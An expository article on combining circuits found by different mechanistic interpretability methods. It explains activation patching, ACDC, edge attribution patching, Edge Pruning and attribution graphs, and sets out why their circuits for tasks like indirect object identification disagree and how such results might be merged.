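# Combining circuits found by different interpretability methods into one claim

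## What a circuit is and how discovery methods find one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a neural network computes its answers by tracing the computation through the network's parts. Much of their work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who describe it, carries out one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers found the first circuits by hand, through long series of experiments. Programs now do much of the searching, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a single software library of thirteen such algorithms. Different programs often return different circuits for the same behaviour. To explain how the network produces that behaviour, researchers then have to combine the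 circuits into one account, much as biologists combine conflicting evolutionary trees for the same species.

### The network as a graph

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which transform the information at a single position. These components pass information to one another through a running sum called the residual stream. Each one reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back.

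Because the stream is a sum, it comes apart into separate contributions. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedded text and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Each term inside the bracket is a connection from an earlier component to component i, and that is enough to draw the network as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, together with the input and the final output. An edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first wrote, which in a transformer means from every component to every later one.

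GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The number is so high because every head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where the head attends, and a value, which determines what information it moves. Of the 32,491 edges, 31,320 end at heads, 1,014 at MLP blocks and 157 at the output.

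A circuit is a subset of this graph's nodes and edges that someone claims carries out a given behaviour. Researchers choose how fine the graph should be. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists options including whole heads and MLP blocks, individual neurons, and a separate node for each token position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because what a circuit contains also depends on how researchers select the edges and measure success.

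### The indirect object task

A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard test case since Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does it (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). A model can solve it by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

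The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) turn the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two other classes complicate later research. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely. Backup name movers do not normally copy the name to the output, but they begin to do so if researchers disable the regular name movers.

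Most discovery methods also need a second, corrupted prompt that differs from the clean prompt only in the respect being studied. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". No name repeats, and the model assigns about equal probability to "Mary" and "John". The wording is otherwise identical, so components that only handle grammar, or only signal that a name should come next, behave the same way on both prompts, and the comparison excludes them.

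The choice of corruption affects what a patching experiment detects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show that if the corrupted prompt swaps the positions of the two names but keeps their roles, the experiment traces which name is the indirect object but not its position. Changing all the names includes every relevant component at once. Wang and colleagues did this by using three unrelated random names.

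### Activation patching

An activation is the list of numbers that a component outputs on a particular text. Activation patching means running the model on one prompt while overwriting some of its activations with those from another, and it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component with its saved, corrupted value. Later components recompute as usual.
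3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed clean run.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

This direction is called noising: it puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and noising one head brings it down to 2.5, that head has a noising effect of 1. Denoising goes the other way. The researcher saves the clean activations, runs the corrupted prompt, restores one component to its clean value and looks for the behaviour to return. If Y(p, M(q)) stands for the logit difference on prompt p when the set of components M has the values it takes on prompt q, then the two effects, in the form that Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give them, are

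noising effect = Y(clean, M(clean)) − Y(clean, M(corrupted))

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, M(clean)) − Y(corrupted, M(corrupted))

Noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, so the two can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising picks out both the head and the neuron, but denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted, whereas the restored neuron already carries the result of the clean run's earlier computation. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit.

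Researchers can patch an edge as well as a node. Patching an edge changes what one component contributes to one later component, without changing what it contributes to any others.

### Four ways to search

Noising all 32,491 edges one at a time is slow even for GPT-2 small and infeasible for large models. It also scores each edge as if the rest of the network always stayed intact. Each of the main discovery methods partly avoids these problems.

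ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, is the greedy method of Conmy and colleagues. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it tries the incoming edges one by one, replacing the edge's activation with the corrupted one and measuring how far the model's predictions now lie from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. With G for the full graph and H for what is left of it, ACDC deletes edge e for good if

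KL(G‖H without e) − KL(G‖H) < τ

and keeps it otherwise. The threshold τ thus acts inside the search, and a researcher who wants a larger or smaller circuit has to run the search again. What comes out is a pruned graph with no scores attached to speak of. Every deletion happens in a graph that earlier deletions have already thinned, so order can matter, and Conmy and colleagues did find one case in which it changed the result. At its best the method is very economical. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

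Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to an activation, to predict what noising would do. For an edge from u to v the score is

EAP(u→v) = (y′ᵤ − yᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here yᵤ and y′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, L is a loss such as the negative logit difference, and ∇ᵥL is its slope with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. However, EAP scores can be poor estimates of the true patching effects. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.27). Averaged over their three tasks, EAP still recovered the hand-found circuits better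 than ACDC did.

One known weakness is a flat slope. The loss may hardly change close to the clean activation and then change a great deal further along, in which case EAP gives an important edge a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over m blends of the two inputs:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (y′ᵤ − yᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1, …, m

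with x and x′ the embedded clean and corrupted prompts. Five steps were enough in their tests. The difference can be large: on subject–verb agreement, plain EAP produced a completely unfaithful circuit until the researchers allowed it 1,000 edges. Both versions output a signed score for every edge, which is not yet a circuit. The threshold comes afterwards, when someone decides how many edges to keep and whether to take the top n by absolute score or to assemble them by a greedy search. Absolute scores matter here, because ranking by signed scores would throw out components like the negative name movers.

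Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, learns which edges to keep. It leaves the model's weights alone and gives every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted activations. The input to component v becomes

Σᵤ [zᵤᵥ yᵤ + (1 − zᵤᵥ) y′ᵤ]

so that z = 1 keeps the edge and z = 0 removes it. Gradient descent then adjusts all the masks together, under a loss that penalises both departures from the full model's predictions and too many surviving edges. The method has two settings that work like thresholds: the target for how many edges to remove during training, and a cut-off at the end (0.5, for example) that rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, its circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than those of the next-best method and matched the model's outputs just as well.

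Attribution graphs change the nodes themselves. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks with features. These are units of which only a few are active at a time and which often correspond to a recognisable concept. For one chosen prompt they put the features in place of the MLP blocks, add a correction for whatever the imitation gets wrong, and freeze the attention patterns. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is then linear, and the edge between them has the weight

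A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

which is the activation of s times a fixed connection strength. There is no corrupted prompt. The result is a weighted graph for a single prompt, often with millions of edges, which a pruning step cuts down to the nodes behind roughly 80% of the influence on the output and then to the edges behind roughly 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary. Frozen attention is the more serious limit for a task like IOI, where the S-inhibition heads do their work by changing where the name movers look: the original graphs cannot show an influence of that kind. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

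### Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. To run a circuit "alone", researchers feed in the clean prompt and replace everything outside the circuit with corrupted or average activations. Wang and colleagues take F to be the average logit difference and compare the model M with the circuit C directly:

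|F(M) − F(C)|

Their 26-head circuit scored 0.46, which means it retained 87% of the model's 3.56. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, prefer a ratio that also takes account of the empty circuit ∅, the model with every component ablated:

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The score can exceed 1, for instance when a circuit leaves out heads that work against the correct answer. A high score alone is therefore ambiguous, and Mueller and colleagues use two summaries across many circuit sizes, one that rewards high performance and one that penalises distance from 1 in either direction.

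Completeness is whether the circuit includes every part that contributes, backups among them. A faithful circuit can fail badly here. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups stepped in. A simpler circuit that left out both the backup and the negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1, smaller than the gap of the full 26-head circuit. To catch such omissions they remove the same set of parts K from the circuit and from the model and require that

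|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

stay small for *every* K inside C. Suppose C lacks the backups and K is the set of name movers. The circuit collapses, the model carries on, and the gap is large. Nobody can check every K, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The best-known circuit in the field does not pass its own completeness test. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a cheaper test, which is to remove the entire circuit from the model and see how badly the task suffers.

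Sparsity is the share of the graph that the circuit does without:

sparsity = 1 − |C|/|G|

where |C| and |G| count edges. (Chen and colleagues use the word for the plain ratio |C|/|G|, so a figure needs its definition beside it.) The 68-edge Greater-Than circuit has a sparsity of about 99.8%. Sparsity pulls against the other two: when two paths do the same job, a search for the smallest faithful circuit has every reason to drop one of them.

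Suppose a researcher runs ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning on the same IOI prompts and draws attribution graphs for a few dozen of them. ACDC returns a pruned graph, EAP-IG returns a list of 32,491 scores, and Edge Pruning returns a mask. The nodes in the attribution graphs are features rather than heads or MLP blocks. All these results concern the same behaviour of the same model, and the researcher has to combine them into one claim about which parts of the model produce the word "Mary".

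## How far the methods disagree, and why

Two methods can find circuits for the same task that differ more than the circuits one method finds for two different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) found this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), a related method that multiplies the same activation difference by a modified gradient. They ran both methods on five language models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions. Each task had 1,000 prompts. For every prompt, each method scored all the attention heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. The circuit for a task consisted of the components that were in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

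Li and Subramani measured agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

The 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks is partly a result of circuit size. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, and a top-10% circuit holds about 24 components. EAP-IG fills nearly all of those places with MLP blocks whatever the task, so its circuits must share most of them. MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits in the two Gemma models, and in one case its circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. RelP circuits for different tasks overlap less, by about 0.38, but that is still more than the 0.23 overlap between methods. Two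 random tenths of a model would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agree more than they would by chance.

Different methods can support opposite conclusions. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG returned a circuit that was 95% MLP blocks, while RelP returned one that was 81% attention heads. A researcher who used only one of these methods would study MLP blocks or attention heads depending on which method they chose. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found disagreement among methods that work on edges. At the same circuit size, ACDC selected largely different edges from the gradient methods, EAP and EAP-IG.

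### Two circuits that both work

Two circuits can overlap very little without either being wrong, which makes low overlap a more serious problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) show this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They modified DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges much as Edge Pruning does, so that after finding one circuit it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. In GPT-2 small this gave two circuits for IOI, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit, run alone with every other edge set to zero, chose the right name on 100% of the test prompts. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 edges. On the other benchmarks, most of them tests of grammar, pairs of circuits found this way overlapped by 5% to 11%.

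The penalty forces the two circuits to differ, so the 4.1% measures how different two working circuits can be rather than how different two methods' circuits usually are. The test is also lenient because it checks only whether "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", which is easier than matching the full model's logit difference.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit therefore does not act as an independent backup. Either it depends on the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the model interferes with it once the first circuit is gone.

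The standard methods were unstable even without such a penalty. ACDC's result can depend on the search order, so Chen, Jin and colleagues shuffled the attention heads within each layer, where the order is arbitrary, and kept the threshold fixed. The IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them and 608 appeared in at least one. With zeros instead of corrupted activations, the figures were 302 and 6,951.

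EAP involves no ordering or randomness, but its circuits still changed when the researchers replaced only the names in the prompts, and the overlap fell as they included more edges. For Edge Pruning, the overlap depended on the training loss. Under the usual loss, which penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, the two least similar IOI circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 0.34. Under a loss that rewards only the right answer, the lowest overlap was 0.064. When the researchers ran the modified DiscoGP 20 times, almost no edges appeared in all 20 runs.

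Figures like these can result from noise in the scores, arbitrary cut-offs, methods that measure different quantities, real redundancy in the model, or graphs drawn in different units. These causes call for different remedies. For example, using more prompts will reduce noise but will not make methods agree if they measure different quantities.

### Sampling noise and thresholds

A discovery method estimates an average effect from a finite set of prompts and then applies a cutoff to the scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this alone can change a circuit. They ran EAP-IG on three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than) and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama). From each set of prompts they drew 100 new samples of the same size with replacement (bootstrapping)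 and repeated the whole search on each. The average overlap between the circuits was 0.561. It was 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

These figures show that circuits differ a good deal even when the method, model and task are the same. They are a rough baseline for the 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP, because the models differ and these figures are for edges, while the 0.23 is for whole components.

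Some of the variation is real. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, and found that an edge's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's approximation adds noise, and its scores often had a standard deviation larger than their mean. A small change in the sample of prompts can therefore move edges near the cut-off in or out of the circuit.

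Changing the settings appeared to have larger effects. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants. One of the resulting circuits had an overlap of just 0.071 with the most central of the seven. However, those two circuits had only nine and six edges, so they shared a single edge, and a second shared edge would have roughly doubled the overlap. Each of the seven circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how much circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour would disagree.

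Better scoring can remove part of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation, as if the activation moved at a constant rate between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a method called CEAP, which multiplies the slope at each step by the change in activation during that step:

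CEAP(a) = Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where a is the activation on an edge and M is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference. A small example shows why this matters. Let x run from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), and suppose that an edge has the activation a = x² and contributes a² to the output. Its true effect is 1. With many small steps CEAP gives it a score of 1, but EAP-IG gives it 2/3, and so ranks it below an edge that contributes in a straight line and has a true effect of only 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove the general version: for contributions that simply add up, CEAP always puts the edges in the right order and EAP-IG sometimes does not. In their tests on four models, CEAP circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

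### Methods that measure different things

Two methods with no noise could still return different circuits, because they may measure different quantities. The prompts are one source of difference. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups that shared almost nothing between their circuits, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Méloux and colleagues' high figure for paraphrased prompts does not contradict this, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts and they averaged the scores over a whole data set before choosing edges.

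Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task also works on another. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with two people and with three. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't show whether the search has merged separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also mixed addition problems in equal parts with questions about which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 matches the full model. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found on the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The edges of the mixed circuit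 show that the search had joined two mechanisms into one circuit. Of these edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the boxes circuit, and 2% to neither.

Methods also differ in what they put in place of a removed activation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other prompts "disagree completely about the same neurons". Some disagreement is expected, because zeroing a neuron removes everything it contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt, while using a value from another prompt changes only the part that varies. The choice does not always matter this much. Li and Subramani removed component-level circuits both by zeroing them and by substituting average activations, and the resulting accuracy drops had a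 correlation of 0.97.

### AND, OR and additive gates

Of the differences between methods, researchers understand the direction of patching best. In their work on circuit completeness, Chen, Yang and colleagues derive which edges noising and denoising can each find. They sort edges by how a component combines its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an additive gate (ADDER) contributes its own share.

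Suppose a component has two inputs and feeds directly into the output. Each input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so there are few enough cases to list them all.

| Gate | Clean run | Noise one input | Noise both | Corrupted run | Denoise one input | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

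Noising a single input lowers the output by 1 at an AND gate or an additive gate, but does not change it at an OR gate. Denoising a single input raises the output by 1 at an OR gate or an additive gate, but does not change it at an AND gate. So a method that noises one edge at a time finds every AND edge and misses every OR edge, and a method that denoises one edge at a time does the reverse. Both methods find additive edges.

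Methods that test each edge with earlier deletions still in place do slightly better. When ACDC noises the first input edge of an OR gate, the output doesn't change, so ACDC deletes that edge. Noising the other edge then breaks the gate, so ACDC keeps it. Which edge survives depends only on the search order. Edge Pruning also keeps one OR edge, because a circuit with neither would be unfaithful and a circuit with both would incur the sparsity penalty twice. Which edge it keeps depends on the starting values of the masks. With denoising instead of noising, both methods find all the OR edges and one edge of each AND gate.

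Gradient methods find none of the edges that single patches miss. Chen, Yang and colleagues show this in a one-layer transformer whose two heads each output 1, so that their sum x is 2 on a clean run and 0 when both are removed. The gates are

AND: ReLU(x − 1)

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. EAP in the noising direction takes the slope at x = 2. There the AND gate has a slope of 1, but the OR gate is flat, and both of its edges get a score of zero. In the denoising direction EAP takes the slope at x = 0, and the two gates change places. The researchers ran the methods on this model, and all three behaved as the argument predicts.

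They tested plain EAP, and the result does not apply to EAP-IG, which averages the slope over the range from x = 0 to x = 2. Each of these gates has a slope of 1 on half of that range and 0 on the other half, so with enough steps every edge of either gate gets a score of about ½. EAP-IG therefore partly mixes the two directions, and whether it finds an AND or an OR edge depends on the cut-off. This may explain some of its disagreement with RelP, since Li and Subramani took RelP's gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising.

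Researchers describe the direction of the common methods differently. Chen, Yang and colleagues treat ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning as noising methods in their original form. Méloux and colleagues say that restoration, from the corrupted state to the clean one, is common in studies such as those behind ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG. Anyone who wants to know what could be missing from a particular circuit therefore has to check the code that produced it.

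The gates also explain why faithfulness and completeness favour different circuits. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains all the AND edges, all the additive edges and any one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains all the OR edges, all the additive edges and any one edge from each AND gate. A search for the smallest circuit under either criterion will therefore leave out real parts of the mechanism, chosen arbitrarily.

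### Do the gates exist in GPT-2?

Real activations are not zeros and ones, and the proofs do not apply directly to most components because they sit several steps from the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They ran ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning with both noising and denoising, and labelled edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as additive. For each component that received such edges, they removed either one or two of them at random, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

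Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did very little. Removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR result partly follows from the labeling, because an edge is labeled OR only if noising found no effect. The AND and additive results are better evidence because the sorting doesn't determine how much damage removing a second edge adds.

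The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit has 100 edges and the denoising circuit has 60, the smaller circuit will lack many additive edges, which will then look like AND edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept the noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found that the sorting worked acceptably when the sizes were about equal. They adopted equal sizes as a rule and also proposed a search that scores both directions together.

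The sorted edges fit what Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand about IOI. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, needs input from both a duplicate token head and a head that looks at the previous token. OR gates mostly collect heads with the same function, such as the induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The output adds up the contributions of the three name movers. Since the edges into an OR gate do the same job, two methods that each keep a different edge may have found the same mechanism, even though an overlap score counts the two edges as a disagreement.

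### Redundancy in the model

At an OR gate, both inputs are active on the clean prompt, and either one alone is enough to produce the output. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit, which take over only when the regular ones are disabled, are a harder case. Chen, Jin and colleagues compare them with the hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. In the hydra effect, another component compensates when an important head or layer is removed.

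Patching in either direction can miss a backup of this kind. Noising it in a clean run changes little, because the regular heads are already copying the name. Denoising it should not help much either, because the restored activation comes from a clean run, where the backup was not yet copying the name. To detect the backup, a method has to remove the regular heads first and then test it, which is how Wang and colleagues came across it. ACDC could do the same if its search happened to delete the regular heads early.

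Backups also make the regular heads look less important than they are, because noising a name mover shows only the damage that its backups don't compensate for.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their pairs of IOI circuits are not backups, because both circuits are active while the model runs normally. Their experiment does not quite establish this. They test a circuit by setting about 96% of the model's edges to zero, which is far more drastic than disabling a few heads, and components may behave differently as a result.

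They also argue on theoretical grounds that any large network is likely to contain many faithful circuits. If a network has tens of thousands of edges that contribute roughly additively to the answer, there are so many possible subsets of edges that many must add up to nearly the same total. The answer stays the same as long as the totals differ by less than the model's margin of confidence. But a subset could reach the right total by coincidence, and it is not obvious that such a subset should be called a mechanism.

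Even a network small enough to search completely can have many explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) checks every possible circuit in a small MLP trained on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It finds 85 circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour with perfect accuracy, each consistent with an average of 535.8 different assignments of logic gates. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that the criteria for a good explanation do not single one out, and more data would not help. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from the instability they measured in EAP-IG. Both non-identifiability and noise would produce unstable circuits, so a researcher cannot determine the cause from the instability alone.

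The evidence is mixed on whether circuits with low overlap are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits on separate bands of inputs to one task. With ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, the circuits had no consistent advantage on the band they came from, which suggests that they perform the same function with different edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits that result from different but defensible choices of analysis, and finds that they are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test each pair to find out whether the two circuits perform the same computation in different ways or compute somewhat different things.

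### Different units

The methods do not all divide the model into the same parts. Li and Subramani repeated their whole comparison using individual MLP neurons instead of heads and MLP blocks. With neurons, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for one task overlapped by 0.16.

The kind of circuit found also depended on the components used. With heads and MLP blocks, the circuit for a task covered a median of 88.6% of the EAP-IG circuit for a single prompt, but removing it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With neurons, the task circuit covered only 3.9% of a single prompt's circuit, but removing it lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit did. Depending on the components, the same method thus supports either the claim that a task has a stable circuit shared with other tasks or the claim that it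 has a specific circuit that hardly recurs from prompt to prompt.

Li and Subramani studied Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, another kind of network trained to split a model's activations into features. They found 256 features that recurred on at least half of the IOI prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but removing the top features of each individual prompt lowered the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. In this case, selecting features by how often they recurred across prompts kept the part of the computation that does not decide the answer.

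A circuit of attention heads and a circuit of features have no units in common, so their Jaccard overlap is always zero, even if both describe the same computation. A meaningful comparison requires translating one circuit into the units of the other.

### A small network and four circuits

In a real model nobody knows the full list of edges that matter, so nobody can check what a rule for combining circuits has lost. A toy network avoids the problem. The one used from here on has a structure that comes from an illustration by Chen, Yang and colleagues, with one AND gate, one OR gate and a sum:

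B1 = A1 AND A2

B2 = A3 OR A4

output = B1 + B2

Edges a1 and a2 run from A1 and A2 to B1, edges o1 and o2 run from A3 and A4 to B2, and edges d1 and d2 carry B1 and B2 to the output. These six edges are the true mechanism. A seventh edge, s, has no effect on the behaviour. Every A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so the full network outputs 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

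Four hypothetical methods search this network. Apart from s, each returns what the gate analysis predicts for a method of its type. The last column gives each circuit's output on the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit set to 0.

| Method | Type of search | Edges found | Output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Noising, gradient (like EAP) | a1, a2, d1, d2, s | 1 |
| M2 | Noising, greedy (like ACDC) | a1, a2, d1, d2, o2 | 2 |
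| M3 | Noising, learned mask (like Edge Pruning) | a1, a2, d1, d2, o1, s | 2 |
| M4 | Denoising, gradient | o1, o2, d1, d2 | 1 |

M1 finds the AND gate and both edges to the output, but the OR gate is flat on the clean prompt, so B2 gets no input and the circuit's output is only 1. M2 tests o1 first and deletes it, so it must keep o2. M3 keeps o1 by chance. M4 finds the whole OR gate but misses the AND gate, so its circuit's output is also only 1. The false edge s appears in M1 and M3 because both used the same flawed set of prompts. The corrupted prompts in that set also change something unrelated to the task, such as sentence length, and s carries that information.

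Overlap between these circuits is a poor guide to which are right. M1 and M3 overlap most, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.83, but one of their five shared edges is false. M2 and M3 both reproduce the full output of 2, yet their overlap is only 0.57 because they include different edges of the same OR gate. M1 and M4 overlap least, at 0.29, but together they contain all six true edges and only one false edge, s.

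## Putting the circuits into one comparable form

The four toy circuits are easy to compare because each is a list drawn from the same seven edges. Real methods return results in different sizes and formats, so a researcher who counts votes without preparing the results first will mistake noise and format differences for disagreement about the mechanism. The preparation has five steps: get a stable result from each method, match the circuits' sizes, choose one unit, put any scores on one scale, and enter the votes in a table. The first four steps draw on published work, nearly all of which combines repeated runs or settings of a single method. The vote table and its translation into trees are new, since nobody appears to have published work applying tree consensus to circuits.

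### One stable vote per method

If a method's circuit changes from one sample of prompts to the next, a single run is a poor basis for its vote. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to steady EAP-IG for a contest built on the MIB benchmark. They scored the edges on ten samples of the data and found that some changed sign, which means they helped the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another. This happened to 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and to 6.5% in a small Qwen-2.5 model on multiple-choice questions. To remove such edges, the researchers drew τ = 10 bootstrap samples, took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each edge's scores, and computed the interval

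μ ± 1.96 · σ/√τ

They kept an edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold on the side of its sign.

Whether the filter helps depends on what the circuit is for. On validation data, it improved the benchmark's measure of high performance in all six combinations of model and task, for instance from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 small on IOI. But it worsened the other measure, distance from the full model's behaviour, in four of the six. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, that distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Edges with a steady sign make a circuit that performs well, but the model's behaviour also seems to depend on edges that the filter removes.

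The interval is also too narrow. The spread of bootstrap scores already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's average score, so dividing it by √10 shrinks the interval to about a third of its proper width. More bootstrap runs would shrink it further, even though they add no new prompts.

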